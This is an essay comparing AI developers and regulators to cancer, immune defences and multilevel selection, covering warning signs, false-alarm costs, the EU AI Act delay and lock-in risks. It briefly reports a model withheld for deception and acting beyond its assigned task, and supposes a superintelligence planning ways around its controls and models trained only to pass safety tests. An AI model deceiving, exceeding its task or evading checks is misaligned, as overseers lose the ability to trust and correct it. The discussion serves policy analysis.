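Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, reply that Peto's puzzle was always that cancer increases with body size far less than expected from the number of cells, not that it doesn't increase at all. An earlier survey led by Compton, *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates*, had called the increase "contrary to Peto's Paradox", but their point still seems right. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that body mass varies 40,000-fold across mammals but the burden of mutations only about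 threefold. Butler and colleagues also accept that large birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth, so much of the dispute is about what "paradox" means.

The size of the increase is still uncertain. Dujon, Biro and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* and found that malignant tumours were more common in larger mammals but deaths from cancer were less common. Both estimates had wide margins of error.

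Dogs may be a better guide to AI than elephants. Larger dog breeds do die of cancer more often than smaller ones, perhaps because breeders increased their size faster than better defences could evolve. The AI industry has also grown very quickly. A regulator that could supervise it at its present size might fail after two more years of growth, even if the regulator became no more corrupt and no less competent.

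### Suppression selects for evasion

The immune system destroys the tumours it recognises and leaves the others to grow. Ikeda (2025), in *Cancer immunotherapy in progress*, describes how Robert Schreiber and colleagues showed this by giving a cancer-causing chemical to normal mice and to mice without lymphocytes, the white blood cells that recognise specific targets. The mice without lymphocytes developed tumours sooner and more often.

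The researchers then transplanted tumours from both groups into other normal mice. All the tumours from normal mice grew, but the new hosts rejected 40% of those from mice without lymphocytes. The tumours from normal mice had already survived an immune attack, which had eliminated the easily recognised ones.

A similar comparison could help evaluate a safety test for AI. Suppose a regulator gives the test to some developers that have prepared for it and others that have never seen it, and 40% of the unprepared developers fail but none of the prepared ones do. Preparation may have made the models safer or only taught them to pass the test. An unannounced test of the same dangers would help distinguish between these explanations, because safer models should do well on both tests.

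Most cells display fragments of their proteins on surface molecules called MHC, which lymphocytes inspect. Many tumours display less MHC, which helps some of them evade the immune system. Natural killer cells partly counter this, because they can attack a cell for lacking MHC. A regulator could adopt the same rule by treating a missing safety report as grounds for an inspection.

Blocking one of the ways a tumour escapes the immune system often isn't enough. Tumours exploit signals that restrain immune cells, and drugs called checkpoint inhibitors block those signals. These drugs have transformed the treatment of some cancers, but Ikeda reports that in most tumour types only 10% to 30% of patients benefit. Stronger immune attacks can also damage healthy tissue, as in autoimmune disease.

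### Cancers that outlive their hosts

A few cancers spread between animals as living cells. *The ecology and evolution of wildlife cancers* counts nine: one in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and six in shellfish such as clams. The dog cancer spreads mainly through mating, and all its tumours today descend from the cells of one dog that lived 4,000 to 8,500 years ago (Baez-Ortega 2019).

Tasmanian devils spread two cancers by biting one another's faces. *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils* (Stammnitz, Gori and colleagues, 2023) uses mutations to estimate when each one began. The older cancer dates from about 1986, but nobody observed it until 1996. The newer one dates from about 2011, and researchers found it in 2014. The delay may have been shorter partly because people were by then looking for such tumours.

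The two Tasmanian devil cancers evade the immune system in different ways. The older cancer's cells display little MHC. The newer cancer's cells usually display it, but their MHC closely resembles that of the devils they infect, which may be why the devils don't reject them. A developer could likewise escape notice by withholding its records or making them look like other developers' records.

Transmissible cancers vary greatly in how much harm they do. A dog's immune system usually controls the canine tumour, whereas the older Tasmanian devil cancer kills nearly every animal it infects, according to *Immunology of naturally transmissible tumours* (Siddle and Kaufman, 2014). The devil became officially endangered in 2008. Its decline has since slowed, and models predict that the species will survive at low density, according to *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence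 to endemism*.

A defector may also survive for a long time in poor condition. The dog cancer has accumulated harmful mutations, and the University of Cambridge's *The curious tale of the cancer ‘parasite’ that sailed the seas* quotes Baez-Ortega as expecting it to disappear eventually, though probably not for tens of thousands of years. Governments therefore shouldn't count on reckless developers to ruin themselves before they do serious damage.

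Aktipis and colleagues cite models in which cheating over resources favours mobile cells, since a cell that has spoiled its surroundings gains by leaving them. The nearest counterpart in AI is a developer that loses the trust of one country and moves to another. A company's influence can also outlast its failure, because its staff can join a rival, a buyer can acquire its models, and any weights it has published remain available.

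### Signs of failure among AI developers

Each form of cheating in Aktipis and colleagues' list suggests something that an auditor, a regulator or a journalist could look for:

| What cancers break | Counterpart among developers | Observable sign | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on division | Growth past agreed limits | Electricity use or chip purchases are too large for the training a developer has declared | It is serving more customers |
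| Controlled cell death | Refusal to withdraw a model | A model stays on sale for weeks after its developer confirms a serious flaw | Hospitals need time to replace it |
| Sharing of resources | Capture of shared computing or electrical power | One developer reserves most of a region's new supply and leaves much of it unused | Construction is late |
| Division of labour | Leaving safety work to others | A developer uses its rivals' safety tests and warnings but contributes almost none | It is new and has few staff |
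| Upkeep of the shared environment | Damage to public information or trust | Outsiders repeatedly discover incidents that a developer knew about and did not report | Reporting rules are unclear |

Growth is the easiest sign to observe but probably the least informative on its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one developer in ten is cheating, and that unexplained growth appears in 90% of cheats and 30% of honest developers. A developer showing such growth has only a 25% chance of being a cheat. If the developer also shows a second, independent sign that appears in 60% of cheats and 10% of honest developers, the chance rises to 67%. This example suggests a use for the distinction between demographic and economic cheating. Growth deserves investigation mainly when a developer is also neglecting safety work, monopolising resources or misleading the public.

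The comparison fits least well in the division of labour row. A cancer cell cheats by failing to specialise, but a developer that leaves safety testing to a specialist laboratory may be acting sensibly. The developer is cheating only if it neither pays for the work nor acts on the results. In the first row, the problem is that developers have not yet agreed on any limit to exceed.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

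OpenAI recently provided an example of the opposite of the second sign. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this was because the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). That ability would have made its tendency to exceed instructions more dangerous.

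The decision resembles controlled cell death, in which a cell's own machinery detects damage and kills the cell before the damage can spread, without needing an outside enforcer. OpenAI likewise found the fault in its own tests and gave up the sales that a more capable model would have brought.

But a cell that destroys itself is gone, while OpenAI lost only one product. It kept its staff, computing power and what it had learned from the training run, all of which it could use to build another model. The cancellation is closer to the other response that *TP53* can trigger, in which a cell stops dividing while it repairs its DNA. Cancelling a release also doesn't delete the model or prevent its developer from using it internally. Jain said OpenAI wants its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

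The reasons for restraint differ too. A dying cell's genes benefit because identical copies survive elsewhere in the body. OpenAI has no comparable stake in its rivals' survival, so it needed some other reason to hold back. It may have been protecting the public, and it may also have expected a deceptive product to drive away customers. The cancellation was also less expensive because OpenAI had other products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before.

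The case is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up a release for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence about what OpenAI would do if a rival were about to overtake it. A cell's response to DNA damage is automatic, whereas a company sets its own safety standard and can lower it for commercial reasons. An agreement that fixed the standard in advance and let an outside auditor see the results would make the company's restraint more like the cell's.

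### A developer, a regulator or a state

The right response to a warning sign depends on what has failed. If one company shows several signs while its rivals follow the same rules, the problem is probably that company. Such a company is like a tumour in an otherwise healthy body. The regulator can restrict its computing power, order it to withdraw a model or take away its licence.

People with Li-Fraumeni syndrome often develop more than one cancer because they carry a fault in the gene *TP53* throughout the body. Similarly, if several unrelated companies start breaking the same rule, the cause is more likely to be the regulator than the companies themselves. Closing one reckless developer would still leave an understaffed regulator short of inspectors, just as removing one tumour leaves the faulty gene in place. Aktipis and colleagues similarly write that cancer depends on poor detection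 and suppression as well as on cheating cells.

A state that shelters a defecting company is a harder problem, because it could stop the company and chooses not to. Tumours sometimes get similar protection from the body itself. Ikeda notes that regulatory T cells, which normally prevent excessive immune attacks, often collect in solid tumours and help to suppress the immune response. A government might hide a developer's violations, refuse to admit inspectors or exempt the developer because it wants the model for its army.

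Other countries could distinguish a weak regulator from a sheltering state by giving the government good evidence of a violation. A regulator that had missed the violation should act on the evidence. A government that was protecting the developer would dispute the evidence, classify it or look for whoever had leaked it. A captured regulator might do the same, so this test works best if the evidence also reaches ministers or legislators who do not depend on the industry.

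More inspectors would help a weak regulator, but not a country whose government tells them to ignore violations. Other states would have to use treaties, restrictions on chips or an offer valuable enough to change that government's mind. Animals have no equivalent to these measures, since healthy Tasmanian devils cannot negotiate with infected ones.

### Is superintelligence itself a cancer?

Some people apply the analogy to superintelligent AI as well as to the companies that build it. They compare a superintelligence to a cell that has escaped every limit on its size and reproduction. Such a cell can overpower any neighbour, and each group of cells may be under pressure to produce one before another group does. Yet the most capable living things are bodies in which trillions of ordinary cells cooperate, not enormous single cells. On this view, humanity should improve its institutions instead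 of building a superintelligence that it could not control.

The argument is right that individual strength does not settle the outcome. A tumour cell faces a whole immune system, so the relevant contest is between a superintelligence and an organised civilisation, not one person. The argument also gives a plausible account of how fear of other developers can drive a race that nobody wants.

However, the history of life is less reassuring than the argument implies. Selection among vast numbers of organisms discarded those with poor defences against cancer, yet many animals still die of it. Humanity has only one civilisation to test. Most tumours also start from nothing in each host, whereas an AI system could copy itself and keep everything it had learned. Tumours adapt through undirected mutation, but a superintelligence might study the controls on it and plan ways around them.

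Large bodies also get their intelligence from brains, which process far more information than any other tissue and direct much of what the body does. Someone who wanted to build superintelligence could therefore compare it to a new brain rather than a tumour. Biological evidence can't settle which comparison fits, because that depends on whether people could keep the system working for them.

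## The costs of suppression

A stronger defence against cancer can shorten an animal's life. The best-known evidence comes from mice with an overactive form of p53, the protein encoded by the tumour-suppressor gene *TP53*.

### Mice that resisted cancer and aged early

*p53 mutant mice that display early ageing-associated phenotypes* (Tyner, Venkatachalam and colleagues, 2002) describes mutant mice produced by accident. An attempt to alter one copy of the p53 gene deleted its first half, and the remaining fragment seemed to make the protein from the normal copy more active. None of the 35 mutants developed a life-threatening tumour, compared with over 45% of their normal littermates. But the mutants' median lifespan was only 96 weeks, against 118 for the littermates. By 18 months almost all the mutants had lost weight and had hunched backs. Their bones later thinned, their wounds healed slowly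 and several of their organs shrank.

The mice probably aged early because tissues need dividing stem cells to replace worn-out cells, and overactive p53 holds back healthy stem cells as well as dangerous ones. The experiment has some weaknesses, since the deletion also removed a neighbouring gene and the researchers could not detect the p53 fragment in the animals' tissues. However, mice with two other alterations to p53 also aged early.

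Later experiments suggest that the timing of p53 activity matters more than the amount. Carrasco-Garcia, Moreno and colleagues (2017), in *Increased Arf/p53 activity in stem cells, aging and cancer*, explain that another protein normally breaks p53 down until a cell comes under stress. In the mice that aged early, p53 escaped this control and stayed active. Mice with an extra intact copy of the p53 gene kept the control, had fewer tumours and aged normally. Adding an extra copy of *Arf*, a gene that helps to activate p53, raised median lifespan by 16%, according to LabOnline's *Arf, Arf for super-p53*. These mice outlived normal ones even when the researchers excluded deaths from cancer.

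Natural differences in p53 may still involve a trade-off. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *A polymorphism in the tumor suppressor p53 affects aging and longevity*, gave mice one of two common human variants of the gene. Mice with the variant that suppresses tumours less well had a higher risk of cancer but a longer median lifespan. The gain was 62 days in a strain where about one mouse in six died of tumours, but only about 15 days in a strain where a third did. Two strains are too few to establish a pattern, but a weaker defence should help less where cancer is more common.

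For AI developers, a rule that imposes the same heavy checks on every model update would be like permanently active p53. A rule that imposes them only after a warning sign, such as a sudden jump in a model's ability to write malware, is closer to having extra intact copies of p53. Such a rule also needs to specify when the checks end, since the mice that aged early had no way to turn p53 off.

### Attacks on healthy tissue

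The immune system has to recognise microbes it has never encountered, so developing lymphocytes shuffle segments of their genes at random. This gives each cell a different receptor, and some of these receptors inevitably fit the body's own proteins. In type 1 diabetes, for example, such lymphocytes destroy the cells that make insulin. Nathalie Conrad and colleagues examined the health records of 22 million people in the UK and reported in 2023 that about one in ten had an autoimmune disease.

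The body tests many of its lymphocytes before it uses them. T cells mature in a gland called the thymus, where other cells expose them to samples of proteins from all over the body. Most T cells that react strongly to these samples die there. People with a faulty *AIRE* gene, which the thymus needs to make many of the samples, often develop autoimmune disease in several organs. A regulator could copy this step by trying a new safety test on models that experts agree are harmless. If the test flagged many of them, it would not be ready to block releases.

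Strengthening the immune attack on cancer also damages more healthy tissue. In 2015, James Larkin and colleagues reported a trial of checkpoint inhibitors in 945 people with advanced melanoma. One drug alone held the cancer back for a median of 6.9 months and caused severe side effects in 16% of patients. Adding a second drug extended this to 11.5 months but caused severe side effects in 55%. Many patients with a deadly cancer would accept that risk, but few people would take both drugs to prevent a cancer they might never get.

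### When most alarms are false

A safety test for AI has the same problem if few training runs are dangerous. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 runs are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless runs. It catches nine dangerous runs and flags about 50 harmless ones, so roughly 85% of its alarms are wrong. If only one run in 1,000 were dangerous, about 98% of the same test's alarms would be wrong.

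Acting on such alarms can still be sensible. Write *F* for the cost of blocking a harmless run, *M* for the cost of missing a dangerous one, and *p* for the probability that a particular run is dangerous. Blocking the run saves *pM* on average and costs (1 − *p*)*F*, so it is worthwhile if

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm costs $10 million and a miss costs $1 billion, it is worth blocking any run with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. A flagged run in the example has a 15% chance, so blocking it is worthwhile. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this reasoning the smoke detector principle, because people put up with alarms from burnt toast to be warned of a real fire.

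The regulator can also choose how strict to make the test. Suppose a lenient setting catches 60% of dangerous runs and flags 1% of harmless ones, the standard setting catches 90% and flags 5%, and a strict setting catches 99% and flags 20%. With false alarms still at $10 million each, the total cost of misses and false alarms, in billions of dollars, is:

| Dangerous runs per 1,000 | Cost of one miss | Lenient | Standard | Strict | Best setting |
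|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 billion | 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | Standard |
| 1 | $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | Lenient |
| 10 | $100 billion | 400 | 100 | 12 | Strict |
| 1 | $100 billion | 40 | 10.5 | 3.0 | Strict |

A test for a danger should be more lenient when the danger is rarer and stricter when a missed case would do more harm. Much of the disagreement about AI rules is probably about how rare the dangers are and how much harm a missed case would do, and nobody has measured either well.

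False alarms do less harm if an alarm leads to a second check instead of an immediate ban. Similarly, T cells normally need a second signal from another cell before they attack for the first time. Suppose a second, independent test is as accurate as the standard one. About eight of the nine dangerous runs would fail it too, so about one more would be missed. But only two or three of the 50 harmless runs would fail both tests, and the share of wrong alarms would fall from 85% to 23%. Two tests that tend to make the same mistakes would improve the result much less.

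### Losing useful variation

Suppression can also remove variation that would have helped the group. *Cooperation and cheating as innovation* (2017) treats new ways of cheating as innovations. Cells evolve faster than the bodies they belong to, so bodies are vulnerable to cancers and infections that exploit them in new ways. Bodies respond partly with the adaptive immune system, which learns to recognise new threats, and partly with alliances with microbes that can also innovate quickly.

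During an infection, the B cells that make antibodies divide rapidly and mutate their antibody genes about a million times faster than normal, which would be alarming elsewhere in the body. The cells whose antibodies fit the microbe best tend to survive. This process occasionally produces a lymphoma, but a body that prevented all rapid division and mutation would be much worse at fighting new infections.

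Some evidence suggests that suppression can also promote innovation. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* compares 129 lineages of plants, animals, fungi and algae, and finds that those that set their germline aside earlier have more cell types. The relationship is strongest among animals. A strict single-cell bottleneck should also reduce conflict among cells, but it was not associated with more cell types. The benefit of an early germline may therefore come from something other than reduced conflict, such as more flexible development.

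AI rules are most likely to suppress useful variation when they prescribe a method. If a law required developers to monitor models by reading their written reasoning, a company that invented a better method would have to pay for both. If the law instead specified how many dangerous actions a monitor must catch, the company could use only its new method, but the regulator would have to measure the result. The EU's AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new systems under official supervision, much as the immune system allows risky variation in a controlled setting.

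### What regulation does to innovation and small firms

The best measurements of how regulation affects innovation come from other kinds of law. In 2022, Rebecca Janßen and colleagues published a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's app store before and after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. They estimated that the law caused about a third of the apps to disappear and halved the rate at which new ones arrived. Some of the lost apps may have misused personal data, which the law was meant to stop, but the fall in new apps was so large that some useful ones were probably never released.

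Exempting small firms can create a different problem. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied France, where many labour rules apply once a company has 50 employees. Companies just below that size were less likely to innovate, apparently because growth would have brought them under the rules. The economists estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5%, mostly by discouraging small improvements rather than radical inventions. A computing threshold for AI training could similarly make companies stop just below it, though for dangerous models the regulator may want that.

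Unclear rules can themselves be a burden. Ariel Stern found in 2017 that the first company to seek American approval for a new type of high-risk medical device waited about seven months longer than later applicants. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and it shrank once the regulator had published guidelines. Small firms were less likely to be the first to apply.

Established companies can gain from compliance costs, even if they did not lobby for the rules. A $5 million audit takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, but a quarter of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. This difference matters more for companies that build products on frontier models than for those that train them, because training already costs far more than most small companies can afford. Rules for frontier developers should therefore avoid passing the same paperwork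 down to those developers' customers.

### Delaying the defenders

A false alarm can also hold back a model that would have protected people. In July 2025, Google said that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers already knew of and seemed about to exploit. Defenders could then fix it before the attackers used it. A rule that delayed the agent by three months might have left the flaw unfixed without stopping those attackers.

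The threshold formula can include this loss as part of *F*. If delaying a harmless model allowed attacks that cost $500 million, and missing a dangerous one still cost $1 billion, blocking would be worthwhile only for runs with more than a one in three chance of being dangerous. Giving trusted defenders early access would reduce the loss, but someone would have to choose them, and a small hospital is less likely to be chosen than a large bank.

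### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment. Most of these duties were to apply on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect and postponed the duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

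Arguments about cost did much to bring this about. The industry group ACT had told policymakers that the duties were disproportionate for small companies, according to its *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports the European Commission's estimate that its proposal would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs. More than half of this would come from dropping a duty to teach staff about AI, and between €68 million and €204 million would come from the later dates for high-risk systems.

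The total is less than one euro a year per person in the EU. The Commission did not do a separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Lawmakers therefore had an official estimate of what companies would save, which relates to *F* in the false-alarm example, but they seem to have had no comparable estimate of the harm that a delay might allow, which relates to *M*.

Late technical standards, as well as cost, contributed to the delay. Following official standards is the easiest way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, but Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Small firms that answered the Commission's call for evidence asked for guidance, support tools and simpler compliance rather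 than legal changes, which fits Stern's findings on medical devices. Niestadt also cites Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel, who argues that the slow process of writing guidelines favours established companies.

The amendment disappointed people on both sides. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and leave the overregulation in place. Consumer and digital rights groups objected to the delay and to the Commission's plan to end registration for some systems that companies had themselves judged not to be high-risk. National governments and the Parliament's committees wanted to keep a simplified form of registration. This seems sensible, because registration is cheap and gives regulators a list of judgements to check.

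The amendment also made the law stricter where the harm was obvious. It banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. But it postponed until August 2027 the deadline for national sandboxes, which could help small firms test products before the main duties apply.

The case is weaker evidence about frontier developers than it may seem, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025 and the amendment did not postpone them. More broadly, companies may take the next deadline less seriously, because a company that had prepared for August 2026 spent its money earlier than a rival that waited. Regulators could avoid this by setting a date only once the standards and tests exist, or by starting with duties that need neither, such as reporting serious incidents.

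### Overreach and lock-in

The largest potential harm is political, because a body strong enough to stop every reckless developer could also stop dissent. Even honest enforcers could do this, since they may believe that their critics are dangerous and see dissenters, like defectors, as breaking a rule that others keep.

A government that can block a model because it helps people make weapons can use the same procedure to block one that produces criticism of the government. China already combines the two kinds of control. Its rules for public chatbots, in force since August 2023, require their output to reflect "core socialist values". The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials were testing how companies' models answered politically sensitive questions.

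AI could also make such control last. Dictatorships have often ended because the ruler died, the army changed sides or a foreign power intervened. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove many of these causes of change. A regime could store its goals in AI systems, keep many copies, check them against one another for errors and use them in place of officials and soldiers who might disobey. If it faced no rivals, its initial values could persist for a very long time, including any moral mistakes, just as a world that had fixed its values in 1700 would probably have kept slavery.

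History partly supports the usual reply that narrow, reviewable rules prevent this. Such a law could cover only training runs above a certain size, leave a model's opinions unregulated, allow appeals to a court and expire after a few years unless legislators renewed it.

England's Licensing Act of 1662 limited the number of master printers, required approval before publication and allowed searches for illegal presses. Parliament meant it to stop seditious and heretical books, but it also protected established printers from competition. Parliament passed it for only two years, then renewed it repeatedly. It lapsed from 1679 to 1685 and ended for good in 1695, when the House of Commons declined to renew it. The expiry date made the law easier to end, but that still took more than thirty years.

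A more recent American case shows how a narrow power can expand. In 2001 Congress made it easier for investigators to demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. They needed a court order, and the power had an expiry date. A secret court accepted the government's view that the law let it collect the phone records of nearly everyone in the country, and Congress renewed the power while the public knew nothing of this interpretation. Edward Snowden revealed the bulk collection in 2013. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised it, and Congress ended it.

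Review therefore worked only once outsiders could see how officials were using the power. An AI regulator should have to publish how it interprets its own powers and how many runs it has blocked, even if it keeps the details of some tests secret.

Narrow rules also let some defectors through. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, considers a technology that would let almost anyone cause mass destruction. Preventing this might require constant surveillance of everyone, which Bostrom recognises could help a tyrant. Training a frontier model still takes a large data centre, so inspectors can watch buildings instead of people. If training one came to need only a few privately owned machines, stopping every defector would mean monitoring ordinary computers.

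Suppose such surveillance would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.1%, and that a permanent tyranny would be equally bad. The surveillance would then be worthwhile only if it added less than 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of tyranny. Nobody can estimate either risk that precisely. It therefore seems better to strengthen other defences while narrow rules still work. Vaccines and secure software, for example, reduce the damage a defector can do without surveillance of the whole population.

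## Where AI developers differ from cells, genes and colony members

An immune system can search every tissue for rogue cells, but a government that searched every home for rogue AI models would violate many people's rights. Bodies and industries also differ in how their parts reproduce, whether the whole competes with others like it, and what the parts can foresee. Each difference weakens some mechanisms for suppressing lower-level selection more than others.

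### Companies grow and copy but rarely reproduce

*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in success that depend on that variation, and inheritance. AI developers meet the first two but seldom have offspring that could inherit their traits. The closest equivalent to reproduction is a spin-off, as when researchers left OpenAI to found Anthropic, but founders often leave because they want the new company to be different.

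Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, puts reproduction at the centre of Darwinism but treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. His criteria include how accurately traits pass on, how much the members vary, and whether success depends on a member's own traits or on its circumstances. Burian, reviewing the book, also lists how far a population leaves reproduction to specialised members. Bacteria in a flask are close to the ideal case, and companies are a long way from it:

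| | Bacteria in a flask | Cells in a body | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accurately do traits pass on? | Very accurately | Very accurately | Poorly, and often with deliberate changes |
| How much do members vary? | A lot, among billions | Little at first | A lot, but among a handful |
| What does success depend on? | Mostly the cell's own traits | Often its position in the tissue | Partly chip supply, contracts and timing |
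| Do members reproduce? | Yes | Yes, but only germ cells found new bodies | Rarely |

*Cancer and intercellular cooperation* cites an argument that body cells meet the minimal requirements for natural selection but are not a paradigm Darwinian population. Tumours still kill people, so lower-level selection can be dangerous even in a population that is a borderline case.

Fair meiosis and germline sequestration are weaker models for AI governance because they act when one generation produces the next, and companies do not reproduce. A licence to train models controls the production of models, but the competing units are companies. Policing does not depend on reproduction because it acts on what members are doing now.

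Organizational ecology, as *Evolution at the Origins of Life?* describes it, explains the variety of companies and other organisations by selection among them. Reydon and Scholz object that its populations are not populations in the evolutionary sense. Organizational ecologists tend to group organisations by type, such as all breweries, whereas descent and interaction hold a biological population together. Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, accepts part of this criticism but distinguishes replicators, which pass on copies of their structure, from interactors, whose success determines how many copies there are. A company would then be the interactor, and its routines, such as how it tests a model before release, would be the replicators. This seems to describe AI developers better, because a dangerous routine can spread through the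 whole industry even though no company reproduces.

### What a market selects

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that a market can favour profitable behaviour even if no company knows what will be profitable. He imagined thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, only the travellers on that road are still driving. By the same logic, the AI developers that survive could be the ones that cut safety work, even if none of them did so to gain an advantage.

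Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter built models of this process in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), in which companies' routines play the role of genes. Profitable companies expand, so their routines spread to more of the industry. Companies with poor profits search for better routines or copy a rival's. Nelson and Winter called the theory "unabashedly Lamarckian", after the naturalist Lamarck, who thought organisms pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

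Imitation can spread a practice much faster than selection. Suppose one of five equally sized developers drops a slow safety test and then grows by 20% a year while the others grow by 10%. After five years, its share of the industry has risen from 20% to only about 28%. But if two rivals copy it straight away, the share of the industry without the test jumps to 60%. A regulator that watched only for unusual growth would notice little in the first case and might miss the second altogether.

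Real markets are also less strict than Alchian's road. In a 2015 study of manufacturers in four countries, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues found that a company's productivity relative to its rivals explained little of how fast it grew. Frontier developers can lose money for years if investors believe in them, so one that loses money through recklessness or caution may not fail quickly.

Boudry and Friederich argue that competition need not make an industry less safe if customers, regulators and liability laws all reward safety. They point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer over the decades even though both industries were competitive. Airlines lose passengers when they seem careless, and the legal settlements that followed the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

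Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than a nuclear reactor, because a reactor fails in a few well-understood ways and a general-purpose AI system can fail in very many. Its developers also understand it less well than engineers understand an aircraft. The larger difference is probably in who bears the risk. Passengers who choose a careless airline endanger themselves, whereas the victims of a pathogen that AI helped to design may never have bought anything from the developer. Customers' caution will protect those victims only if the law makes developers pay for harm to strangers.

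### Selection without reproduction

Some philosophers and biologists go further and deny that natural selection needs reproduction. Papale, Kulish and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction*. Their units, of types A and B, never reproduce. The environment produces them, and an extinction removes them all at regular intervals. But type A units change their surroundings so that the environment later produces more type A units, and the change outlasts the extinction.

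B's began with twice the production rate of A's, but in the version with unlimited resources, A's made up 83% of the population after two extinctions. In another version, the environment at first produced A's in only one of 100 linked compartments, and units had a 1% chance of drifting to a neighbouring compartment during an extinction. Although B's lasted twice as long, A's dominated the whole grid after 20 extinctions. The result depends on the numbers. When B's lasted twice as long and could also alter their surroundings half as effectively as A's, the two types ended up about equally common.

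Papale and colleagues say that such a population has "memory" instead of heredity, meaning that something keeps its composition fairly stable whether or not parents pass on their traits. Industries have memory too. A failed AI developer may leave behind customers who expect a new model every month, or a law that legislators wrote with its product in mind, and later companies have to adapt to these.

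This partly answers the objection about reproduction. Because the simulations never add new variation, they can show one existing type replacing another, but not how something as elaborate as an immune system could arise. They therefore support the claim that reckless developers could take over an industry without having offspring, but give no reason to expect the industry to evolve a defence. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* sensibly treats the remaining question, whether to call such processes Darwinian, as a question of how useful the label is.

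### One world and no rival worlds

Elaborate defences, such as those against tumours, usually come from selection among many wholes. An adaptation at any level requires selection at that level, and selection at lower levels tends to undermine it. In an article for ProSocial World, the biologist David Sloan Wilson calls this general principle Williams' Rule, after George Williams, who insisted on it in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966).

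Wilson illustrates the rule with two experiments by William Muir on laying hens. In one, Muir bred from the most productive hen in each group. Egg production fell sharply within five generations because these hens were bullies that had suppressed their neighbours' laying. In the other, he bred from the most productive groups, and production rose by 160%.

An institution that manages a global danger is a trait of a global society. Selection among global societies cannot produce such an institution, because there is only one. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) says "We have only one patch." The paper is about climate change and other environmental dangers, but the argument applies equally to AI. Meanwhile, competition among smaller groups favours whatever helps them against one another. *Evolution and sustainability* calls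 this the "one planet problem".

States have rivals, but selection among them is slow. Waring and colleagues estimate that there are about 200 nations, with a generation time of roughly 250 years, and 300 million companies, with an average life of less than 20 years, so at least a dozen generations of companies pass for each generation of states. National regulators therefore can't rely on selection among states to keep up with the companies they regulate.

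Because there is only one world, a world inspectorate would have no rivals, and without competition there is no reason to expect a good one to arise or improve without deliberate effort. The lack of rivals would not affect how well an inspectorate works once someone has built it. It could still find an undeclared data centre, for example.

A reviewer of Wilson's article, whose comments ProSocial World also published, recommended accepting it but thought the rule "appears circular". If "group-level adaptation" means a trait produced by selection among groups, the rule is true by definition. The objection is fair given Wilson's wording, but the rule also reflects a factual claim that benefits to a whole rarely become elaborate or reliable without selection among wholes. Muir's first experiment could have counted against that claim if breeding from the best individual hens had raised production.

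Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, distinguish functions from by-products. An earthworm's burrowing aerates the soil and so increases plant diversity, but selection did not favour burrowing for that reason. Under Williams' Rule, a single world cannot evolve adaptations, but it can still benefit from by-products. For example, a country that guards its developers' models against theft purely in its own interest also makes other countries safer.

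### Can design replace selection?

Wilson's own answer to the one-world problem is deliberate choice. People can adopt the welfare of the planet as their goal, try different practices, keep the ones that work and copy them elsewhere. Waring and colleagues partly agree. They note that existing models leave out foresight and that global agreements such as the Montreal Protocol exist anyway. But they think people will have to build such institutions in spite of selection among groups.

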